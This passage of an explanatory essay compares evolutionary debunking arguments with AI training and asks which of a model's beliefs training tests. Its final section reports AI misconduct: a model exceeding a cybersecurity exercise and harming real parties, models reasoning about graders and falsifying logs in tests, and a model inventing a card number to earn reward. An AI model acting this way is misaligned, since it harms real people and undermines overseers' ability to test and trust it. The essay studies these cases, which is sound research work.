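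Suppose a fly is worth 2 units to a frog and a pellet is worth −80, and that an eighth of the frog's encounters are with flies and five eighths with pellets. The first frog loses 49.75 units per encounter on average. If the second frog mistakes flies for pellets, and pellets for flies, 90% of the time, it loses about 44.98. The second frog has far more false beliefs but does better, because it sometimes leaves a pellet alone. The first frog avoids error only because it never distinguishes flies from pellets, even though the difference matters to it.

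Nanay takes a position between Quine's and Stich's. A belief-forming system can be reliable because it rarely gives false alarms or because it rarely misses anything. Avoiding false alarms, such as taking poison for food, matters more where food is plentiful but much of it is poisonous, while avoiding misses, such as overlooking edible food, matters more where food is scarce and safe. Neither kind of reliability is advantageous in every environment, so Nanay denies that selection favours accurate beliefs in general.

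But an animal that has decided to eat an apple must also represent where the apple is, how large it is and how heavy. Errors about these properties spoil the action in any environment. The trade-off between false alarms and misses also disappears, because an animal that places the apple on its left when it is on its right makes both errors at once. Nanay concludes that selection favours a reliable mechanism for these action-guiding representations. An accurate representation can still be fatal, as when it helps someone catch a hand grenade, but the same mechanism also lets people duck.

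This result is secure but applies only to a narrow class of mental states, which Nanay describes as probably unconscious and very different from beliefs. A coding model's beliefs about the order of a function's arguments play a similar role.

### The Milvian bridge

Griffiths and Wilkins (2010), in *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?*, ask the question subject by subject, as Fitelson and Sober recommended. They call a connection between truth and evolutionary success a Milvian bridge, after the battle of 312 AD that the emperor Constantine won, according to tradition, because his Christian beliefs were true. A subject has a bridge if the facts about it affected whether people with beliefs about it survived and reproduced, in a way that makes it reasonable to trust those beliefs.

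| Subject | Is there a bridge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense, such as the positions of nearby objects | Yes | Actions fail when these beliefs are wrong |
| Science | Indirectly | People can use common sense to check scientific methods |
| Morality | No, if moral facts are independent of human attitudes | Evolutionary accounts of moral beliefs make no use of such facts |
| Religion | No | Evolutionary accounts work equally well if the beliefs are false |

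Wilkins and Griffiths defend common sense in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*. They point out that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen. Selection would have removed an organ that uses so much oxygen unless it did something useful, and they find it hard to see what that could be other than tracking truth. They add that it makes no sense to say that the brain tracks fitness instead, because tracking truth is a means to fitness, as efficient breathing is. Stich's false alarms then look like errors an animal must accept to get as much relevant truth as its limited resources allow.

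The word "relevant" limits this defence. Ancestral humans gained nothing from accurate beliefs about quantum physics, so only the indirect bridge supports those.

Wilkins and Griffiths consider several evolutionary explanations of religious belief. One is that people see hidden agents behind natural events because missing a real agent was once more dangerous than imagining one. Others are that shared belief signals loyalty or binds a group together. None of these effects requires the beliefs to be true. On morality, they cite Darwin, who suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They do not conclude that beliefs are false when their evolutionary success isn't linked to their truth, since other reasons might support them.

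In *Evolutionary Debunking*, Kyriacou argues that the principle undermines itself. No one's ancestors survived because they held correct beliefs about Milvian bridges, so the principle fails its own standard. It also relies on norms about how people ought to reason, such as fitting belief to evidence. Kyriacou argues that if evolution doesn't support beliefs about what people ought to do, it doesn't support beliefs about these norms either.

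One response is that the principle, like science, has an indirect bridge because people can assess it with ordinary reasoning. Kyriacou anticipates this and argues that philosophers who defend objective moral facts also use ordinary reasoning, so they would have an indirect bridge too. Another response reduces reasonable belief to probability given the evidence, which would make it an empirical matter. Kyriacou replies that deciding what counts as evidence already requires a norm. For example, seeing a table is good evidence that a table is there when you are at home, but not when you are in a laboratory that projects holograms.

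These objections make it hard to use the bridge as a general test of which beliefs people are entitled to hold. They don't apply to the narrower causal question of whether errors about a subject affected survival, which is the only question the comparison with training depends on.

### Street's dilemma and a reply

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street posed a "Darwinian dilemma" for moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, for instance by making them care for their children. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truth.

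If moral realists say that evolution's influence on human values had no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had ended up near that truth. If they say that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a poor one. Parents who felt they ought to protect their children had more surviving children, which explains why the feeling spread. Adding that the feeling was correct explains nothing further. Street avoids the problem by rejecting realism and holding that moral truth depends on what people value.

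In reply, David Enoch looks for a third factor that explains both moral beliefs and their truth. Selection favoured creatures that valued what helped them survive. If survival is at least to some extent good, those creatures' values would tend to match the moral truth, even though no moral fact ever caused a belief.

The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to show that people can know moral truths. Realists answer that people cannot defend the reliability of their eyesight without relying on observation either. But one observation can conflict with another, as when a straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight. Enoch's premise has no comparable check, and a creature with very different values could defend them with a parallel argument. His reply shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it gives little independent reason to think that selection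 led to the right values.

### Errors that cost little and errors that pay

The consequences of an error also affect what people believe within a single lifetime. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that some beliefs are pleasant to hold, perhaps because they flatter the believer or express loyalty to a group, and that people indulge them more when mistakes do them little harm. He calls this rational irrationality.

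Voting is his main example. Suppose a voter's mistaken view of trade policy would cost them $10,000 if it became law, and their vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Voting on that view has an expected cost to them of a tenth of a cent. The same person may reason carefully about which car to buy, because they alone pay for a bad choice.

Caplan distinguishes rational irrationality from ignorance. People who saw no point in studying a subject would tend to have no firm opinion, or to make errors that cancel out across a population. Rational irrationality predicts confident errors that lean the same way. Bets should reduce these errors because people lose money when they are wrong. Scoring a model's stated confidence works on the same principle.

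The theory requires both that a false belief carry little penalty and that something make it attractive. A model has no obvious counterpart to a voter's pride, so the absence of penalties alone is no reason to expect its beliefs to lean in any particular direction. Whether they do depends on its training text and on what else the reward favours.

Some errors may be rewarded rather than merely go unpunished. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) searched for false beliefs that evolution favoured because they were useful, and set three demanding conditions. The belief must have been systematically beneficial, which rules out lucky accidents. It must be a real belief, which rules out a mouse's habit of running from shadows as a precaution. And the benefit must come from the false belief itself. A car mirror that makes other vehicles look farther away fails this condition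 because the distortion is only a by-product of a wider view.

Of the candidates McKay and Dennett examined, only positive illusions qualified as misbeliefs that benefit the people who hold them. These illusions are people's inflated opinions of their own qualities, their control over events and their prospects. A person who overestimates their chances may try harder and so do better. If McKay and Dennett are right, beneficial misbeliefs are rare in humans, and the best example concerns the believer rather than the outside world.

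### Does perception show the world as it is?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further, arguing that selection has shaped even basic perception to show usefulness instead of truth. Suppose an animal dies if it gets too little water or too much, and it sees every amount of water as one of two colours. If the colours distinguish small amounts from large ones, each will cover both safe and deadly amounts. An animal whose colours separate safe amounts from deadly ones will survive more often, though it cannot see which of two deadly amounts is larger.

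In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and colleagues generalised this in a theorem. One strategy uses its senses to estimate the most likely state of the world, then acts on the payoff of that state. The other responds directly to expected payoff. Across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the second strategy strictly beats the first with a probability of at least

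(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. With 11 perceptions this is 80%, and with 101 it is 98%.

The theorem is weaker evidence against truth-seeking than its title suggests. Its truth-seeking strategy considers only the most likely state and ignores the probabilities of the others. An animal that kept accurate probabilities for every state could use them to weight the payoffs and do as well as the winning strategy. The theorem also assumes one fixed payoff function, so an animal loses nothing by failing to distinguish states that have the same payoff.

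In 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations that changed that second assumption. A person may see a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same both times. The researchers therefore gave simulated agents several independent goals and a perceptual system that stayed the same across them. As the number of goals grew, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately disappeared.

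In the water example, an animal that lumps very small and very large amounts together as "deadly" can drink safely, but if it must also wade across the water, it needs to tell a puddle from a lake. Each new goal makes it harmful to treat some further pair of states as the same. Hoffman's theorem and Berke's simulations are therefore compatible, and they describe opposite ends of a range from few goals to many. Varied goals make perception more accurate only about the features those goals depend on. Theorems about world models apply the same idea to AI systems.

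### From natural selection to gradient training

Much of this applies to training, because gradient descent also changes a system according to the results of its behaviour. A false belief that guides many kinds of scored action with different stakes usually reduces reward, but one like Paul's about witches does not. Fitelson and Sober's point about availability applies too, since models that almost never stated low confidence were slow to learn to do so.

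Evolution and AI training differ greatly in the speed and detail of their feedback. An animal's life yields one result, the number of its surviving offspring, which reflects all its traits together. Pretraining scores a model on each word, so it can correct errors far too small to affect an animal's survival. RL with a single reward for a whole answer is closer to natural selection.

More detailed feedback also weakens the usual reply to Plantinga. Genes build a brain that forms beliefs rather than encoding particular beliefs, such as Paul's about tigers, so selection mostly favours or removes general ways of forming beliefs. Gradient training also shapes general methods, but it can alter a single stored association too. A model could in principle acquire a narrow false belief that increases its reward on one kind of task, without the bad general habit that would reduce its reward on others.

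Models also begin RL with the written results of centuries of human observation and experiment, whereas a newborn animal must rely on its genes and what it learns. A model may be right about a distant star because astronomers checked, even though no task ever rewards it for knowing. It also takes over human errors in subjects where people had no way to check, or where, as with Caplan's voters, mistakes did the writers almost no harm. Such errors tend to be consistent, like the false rules that Krestnikov's models failed to reject.

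Finally, developers choose the tests. A mistake about tigers can get a person killed whatever anyone thinks, but a model graded with a wrong answer key is rewarded for repeating the key's mistakes. Developers can also make reward depend on beliefs it didn't reach before, as Damani and colleagues did by scoring confidence. To do this, they need to know the right answer or be able to check it. They know whether they log a model's conversations, so they could score its beliefs about logging. For moral questions, they would first have to agree on an answer key, and they would write it using the same evolved values that Street's dilemma calls into question.

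## What happens to beliefs about facts that training rarely tests?

Berke's simulated agents perceived the world more accurately when they had more goals. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved related theorems showing that an AI agent can't succeed at a wide enough range of tasks without an accurate world model, an internal account of how its surroundings work and respond to its actions. So if training tasks are varied enough, few facts may go untested, though how few depends on what the theorems assume.

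### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent sees the complete state of its environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules. It has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other.

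On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must achieve at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time. This condition is called a regret bound because regret is how far an agent's result falls short of the best achievable one.

The theorem is that the agent's choices alone reveal the probability *P* that any given action leads from one state to another. Someone who knows only those choices can estimate *P* with an error of at most

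√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a robot can win by betting that a sticky door will open at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or by betting that it will open more often. A competent robot chooses the bet that is more likely to win. If we vary the number 30 until the robot switches bets, we learn roughly how often the door opens. Longer goals, with more attempts, give a more accurate estimate, and halving the error takes goals about four times as long.

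| Depth of goals (δ = 0.1) | Largest error when *P* is 50% | Largest error when *P* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

The last column matters most for rarely tested facts. At a depth of 101, the bound still allows an agent to treat a 1% event as impossible or as more than twice as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, doesn't have to learn about such rare events at all.

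The result holds when the agent is less reliable than the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still recover the world's rules from them with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer any limits on the probabilities of outcomes from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals, even if it chooses perfectly. For example, an agent can pick the better of two doors if it knows which is more likely to open, even if it is badly wrong about how likely either one is to open.

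### Facts that bear on no goal

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), identifies the relevant facts more precisely. It keeps the goal fixed and changes the conditions. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot practise on these patients first. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

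The theorem applies to an agent that makes one decision, which doesn't alter its surroundings. The agent learns how conditions have changed and makes the best decision after every possible change to individual variables. Its decisions then determine the complete network of causes and probabilities among the *ancestors of the utility*, the variables that directly or indirectly influence how well a decision turns out, including those the agent can't see. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decisions, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

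The theorem covers only ancestors, which leaves out many facts. If the hospital records consultations and the recordings don't affect the patients, the doctor can be wrong about the recordings and still treat everyone correctly. The theorem also has exceptions among the ancestors, but only in finely tuned cases. For example, a variable might affect how widely results vary but not their average, so the best decision is the same whatever its value.

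The 2025 theorem applies to every state of the world, but it assumes that the agent can pursue goals about every state, including the state of the recordings. If the agent can't pursue goals about the recordings, and nothing else depends on them, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent knows about them. In effect, each theorem shows that an agent must know certain things to do certain tasks well. Neither gives a reason to expect the agent to know about matters that don't affect those tasks.

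The theorems also assume a competent agent rather than a particular training method. Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data can't reveal the causes. The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed and the agent can observe everything in it, so it doesn't cover a hidden camera or a company that changes its logging policy.

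### How four goals revealed the workings of a robot arm

Experiments suggest that far fewer goals can be enough in practice. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn *Q*-values. A *Q*-value is an agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get for a goal if it takes a particular action now, with later rewards counting for less.

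In a maze with one goal, *Q*-values show whether a step brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which square the step leads to if several squares are equally far from the goal. *Q*-values for a second goal can distinguish those squares if they are at different distances from it. Letcher and colleagues' method, *P*-learning, starts with a guess about the world's rules and adjusts it until it fits the *Q*-values for all the goals. If there are too few goals, many sets of rules fit equally well, and the result depends partly on the initial guess.

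Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is nearly always enough in a finite world without randomness, and that as many goals as there are states are enough when there is randomness. For a continuous world with all-or-nothing rewards, their proof requires infinitely many goals spread over the whole space.

They then tested an agent that fell far short of that requirement. It controlled a simulated arm with two joints and earned reward only when the fingertip came within 0.2 units of a target. There were four targets, each one unit from the base in a different direction, and the arm could reach two units. No reward depended directly on the joints' angles or speeds.

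The rules that *P*-learning extracted from this agent were almost exactly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012, although the *Q*-values had an error of 0.57. The researchers then trained new controllers entirely inside the extracted model and gave them three unfamiliar tasks: reaching a point twice as far away as the training targets, putting the joints at particular angles, and moving them at particular speeds. The controllers were nearly optimal on all three. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

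This is strong evidence that pursuing a narrow goal can force an agent to form accurate beliefs about much more than the goal itself. This is probably because everything in this small environment is connected. A joint's speed determines where the fingertip goes next, so an error about speed soon becomes an error about position, which does affect reward. Letcher and colleagues accordingly limit their hypothesis to "dependent" variables. The experiment provides no evidence that the agent would have learned about something that had no effect on the arm, such as a lamp in the corner.

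It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. Letcher and colleagues studied only agents that learn *Q*-values and see the full state of their world, while GRPO, the common method for training language models described earlier, doesn't learn *Q*-values. New controllers, not the original agent, performed the unfamiliar tasks, so the experiment shows that the agent contained accurate information about speed, but not that the agent could use that information for a new purpose, as it could use a belief.

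### Good directions and a bad map

A model can also predict well without being broadly accurate. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks similar to language models on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

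The researchers made three sets of journeys between intersections: one of shortest routes, one of routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and one of random wandering. The three networks, each trained on one set, all chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. On new journeys, the network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

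Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks identified when two journeys had reached the same place. Two journeys that have reached the same place and share a destination have the same legal continuations. The researchers also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

| Training journeys | Score for recognising the same place (true map = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
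|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest routes | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Even the network with the most varied training seemed to have a poor map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street plan from the routes it generated, the plan included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A plan reconstructed from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate. They concluded that the networks' world models were incoherent.

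*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later revised this conclusion for one of the networks by examining the networks' internal activity instead of just their routes.

| Training journeys | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections with all legal turns recovered | Next intersection identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 18.1% | 23.5% |
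| Nearly shortest routes | 17.1% | 22.3% | 12.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 99.4% | 89.2% |

The network trained on random wandering had an accurate map of the streets and used it. When Beckmann and colleagues altered its internal record of the taxi's position, its next turn usually suited the new position. Its mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's position rather than from false beliefs about the streets. They were most likely when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 still to go. Such situations made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

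The other two networks do seem to have had bad maps. In an earlier test, Vafa and colleagues could identify the current intersection from the shortest-route network's activity in 91% of cases, but that figure averages over journeys, so busy intersections count for more. A network that sees only good routes learns little about side streets or how to recover from a wrong turn. Errors about these did no harm until the networks had to take detours.

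The amount of training data, as well as its variety, may be part of the explanation. There were 91 million random journeys, compared with 31 million nearly shortest routes and 2.9 million shortest ones. The networks trained on random journeys and nearly shortest routes were the same size, so network size isn't the reason.

Even the good map was organised around what was scored in training. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network represented intersections similarly if they had the same legal turns. If it confused two such intersections, its next turn was still legal, and it could often recover its true position from its record of recent positions before the mistake had any effect.

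### Predicting planets without learning about gravity

The taxi networks that lacked a good map failed when their task changed slightly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' paths also learns the law that governs them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

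Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on a small number of true forces and tested its predictions of the rest. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted poorly. The researchers then used a program to find the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five groups of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each group, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance or the second mass.

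A search of this kind will return an odd formula for any messy set of predictions, so the formulas mean little on their own. The comparison with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities is informative, because the same program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols for neighbouring intervals started out unrelated, and the network only partly learned which ones were close together. It can't calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

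Liu and colleagues gave new networks simplified data, with the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each network could see. They then measured how accurately they could determine the force on a planet and the shape of its orbit from simple readings of the networks' activity.

| Past positions visible | *R*² for force | *R*² for orbit shape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
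| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. A network given only two positions calculated the force, as Newton would have. The ellipse method predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise, so a developer who chose between the networks by their predictions would have picked the one with the weaker representation of force.

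Planets do move in ellipses, so the ellipse network wasn't wrong about anything training tested, but it had no accurate answer to a question about force. Lacking an answer is a different problem from holding a confident false belief, though the two look alike when the network has to answer.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. Like the taxi network with similar intersections, it had kept the distinctions that affected the next move and blurred others.

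### Equal scores, different beliefs

Researchers had documented the general problem before large language models became common. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that score equally well on data like the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights, can then affect which one the developers get.

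The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. Setting β to 0.45 and *D* to 4 gives the same rate, so early data can't distinguish the two. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 12% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fit the early data equally well but gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The errors in β and *D* cancel out in the early growth rate, like those of the agent that was wrong about both its meeting and its journey.

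They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from people's genes, each using a different selection from groups of genetic variants that usually occur together. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. The models' rankings in the two groups were barely correlated (0.135).

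More data of the same kind wouldn't have reliably distinguished these models, just as training a taxi network on more shortest routes would give it little information about wrong turns. In the epidemic example, a different kind of evidence helps, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

### What later training does to unused knowledge

Besides leaving false beliefs uncorrected, training can make a model lose true ones. In severe cases, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*, training on a new task damages abilities that the task doesn't use. This is a form of drift, because the lost knowledge is still true.

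The kind of training makes a large difference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained an open 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each subject, they compared RL, which rewarded correct answers, with supervised training on example answers. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the training, including tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions and programming.

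RL improved performance on the new subject while leaving results on the old benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised training reached similar performance on the new subject but substantially lowered results on the old benchmarks, most of all when the new subject was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how much each method changes the model. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Supervised training can shift the model toward answers from another source, which may be very unlike its own. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible answers. The larger the divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, the more the trained model had forgotten about old tasks. For the language models, a simple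 curve based on this measure accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

A small experiment with handwritten digits tested the explanation. The network had to classify each digit as even or odd, but it answered by naming a digit, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. This allowed many sets of correct answers. The researchers also tracked how well the network still recognised pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier. When they chose the correct answers closest to those the original network would have given, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, whichever method developers use.

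These results are reassuring about moderate amounts of RL, but less so about obscure facts. General-knowledge benchmarks mostly cover facts that appear in many texts. A fact that appeared only once in the pretraining text might be more fragile, and losing it would barely change an average score over thousands of questions. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained small models on one subject at a time. Developers of commercial models use RL on many subjects and for much longer, which could move a model further from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is not yet fully understood why models that move further forget more.

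### Telling faded knowledge from uncorrected errors

A model that answers a question wrongly after training may once have known the right answer. Researchers can check by putting the same question to copies of the model saved before and after the later training. If the earlier copy was right, the knowledge has faded or become harder to use. If both copies are wrong in the same way, training probably never corrected the error.

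Researchers have to make the comparison question by question. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 factual questions correctly before RL and 690 afterwards. It may have lost 10 correct answers, or it may have lost 60 and gained 50. The average is the same in both cases, but the model's beliefs have changed much more in the second.

A model that starts getting a question wrong after getting it right may still have the knowledge. The taxi network trained on random wandering gave illegal directions even though its map was intact, because it failed to track its location. A language model might likewise fail to retrieve a fact in an unfamiliar kind of conversation. Asking the question in several ways, or examining the model's internal activity, can help show whether the model lacks a belief or fails to use it.

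The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Developers can protect knowledge from fading by keeping the model close to its original behaviour, but this also protects false beliefs. RL limits forgetting because it relies on answers the model already gives, and that same reliance made Wang and colleagues' models slow to abandon their overconfidence.

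## What do models believe about being watched, tested or in the real world?

A language model in RL is scored on every task. The scores carry information about what the grader rewards, so training keeps correcting the model's beliefs about that, but they carry no information about what happens when there is no grader. By comparison, a network trained on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan had at least a little training data on the side streets.

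A model can be wrong about whether anyone will score its work, whether anyone is watching, or whether the people and systems it affects are real, and it can be right about one of these while wrong about another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with a working internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In those runs, the model would have been right to believe it was in a test but wrong to conclude that nobody real could be hurt.

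### A belief that is right whenever it is scored

Suppose a company trains a model entirely on tests, but only 1% of the model's conversations after release are tests. The company also scores the model's stated probability that it is being tested, using the squared-error penalty that made models' confidence in their answers more accurate.

| Stated probability of being in a test | Average squared error in training | Average squared error after release |
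|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Training would push a model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested to 100%. A proper scoring rule rewards the probability that fits the scored examples, and here every scored example is a test. Because of this selection effect, better scoring would make the belief less accurate after release, when an estimate of 100% is almost always wrong.

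Training also gives the model no reason to learn which clues matter, because every training conversation is a test whether or not it contains them. Suppose an odd detail, such as an implausible company name, appears in 90% of tests and 5% of real conversations. If 10 of every 1,000 conversations after release are tests, the detail will appear in 9 tests and about 50 real conversations. Someone who notices it after release should therefore put the chance of a test at about 15%.

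Including real conversations in training weakens the effect. If a fifth of the scored conversations are real, the best probability is 99% when the detail is present and 30% when it is absent. The model now gains by noticing the detail, although both figures are still much too high for later use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI note that the boundary between tests and real use is already blurring, because developers monitor some real use and build tests from records of real work. Developers could also train on those records. Such data can correct the belief that the people involved are never real, but not the belief that a grader is always present, because the real conversations used in training are scored too.

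Developers don't normally score a model's beliefs about testing, and the model can also draw on general knowledge, such as pretraining text about how many people use AI. Reward is more likely to shape these beliefs indirectly. Suppose a training task asks a model to buy a ticket on a mock website but provides no payment card. A model that thinks the website is real stops and earns no reward, but one that correctly thinks it's fake may invent a card number, which a badly built task may accept and reward.

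### Reasoning about graders increases during RL

OpenAI's researchers use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario it was given. For example, a model filling in a survey might speculate that a hidden evaluation will compare its answers.

Researchers followed a version of o3 through part of its RL training for capabilities, before any safety training, and gave it alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though its training included no such tests. On difficult engineering tests the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

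In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Incentives made a difference in another scenario. When the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its release, its remarks about evaluation increased significantly over training. They did not when scoring below the threshold would block release instead.

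Although the model talked more about tests over the same period, it did not become significantly better at distinguishing records of real use from records of tests when asked. The researchers suggest that training changed how readily the model raised the subject, but not its ability to tell the two apart.

A model can also be wrong about what an unfamiliar grader rewards. Training corrects its beliefs about the graders used in training, but a new grader may reward something different. For example, a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still conclude that obedience earns the reward, when the test is whether it will refuse a dangerous instruction.

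Metagaming was rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The model showed no awareness in any of these passages that it was in real use. The selection effect predicts this error, but a search for remarks about grading will mostly find models that suspect grading, so it is weak evidence of what models believe in the other 99.9% of cases.

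Safety training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of the RL run and release. In the log scenario it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

### Where the remarks come from

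Models can learn to talk about tests by copying such talk. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released saved copies from every stage of training. The researchers gave the copies 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each, and used a second model to check the written reasoning for remarks about a possible test.

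| Training stage | What the model learned from | Remarks about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | About 1.2% of reasoning passages at the end |
| Supervised training | Example answers from another model | Rose to a high level |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Fell sharply |
| RL with verifiable rewards | Its own scored answers | Rose by about half on average |

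OLMo 3 learned to imitate example answers from DeepSeek-R1. On a large set of safety questions, 21% of those answers mentioned a possible test. Supervised training rewards a model for reproducing such a remark whether or not it is true of the model's own situation. In preference training, 8% of the better answers contained the remark, compared with 1.6% of the worse ones. Even the better answers contained it far less often than the DeepSeek-R1 answers, so preference training would not necessarily make the remark more common.

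Imitation of another model can't directly explain the later rise, because in RL a model learns from its own answers. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a similar result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers removed every example that mentioned a test from the data for a short round of training, and such remarks still became more common.

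All 444 requests given to OLMo 3 were tests, so the model was correct whenever it raised the possibility that it was being tested. The study measures how often the model did this, but can't show whether it would do so less often in real use.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test because it has a false belief about something else, such as the date. Its pretraining text ends before its release, so the true date may seem wrong to it. Hobbhahn reports that test designers sometimes have to change a scenario to fit a model's false beliefs, including those about the current date, or the model will conclude that the scenario is a test. One OpenAI model would not accept that a successor called o4 could exist, so the designers rewrote the whole scenario.

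### When Claude took the real internet for a simulation

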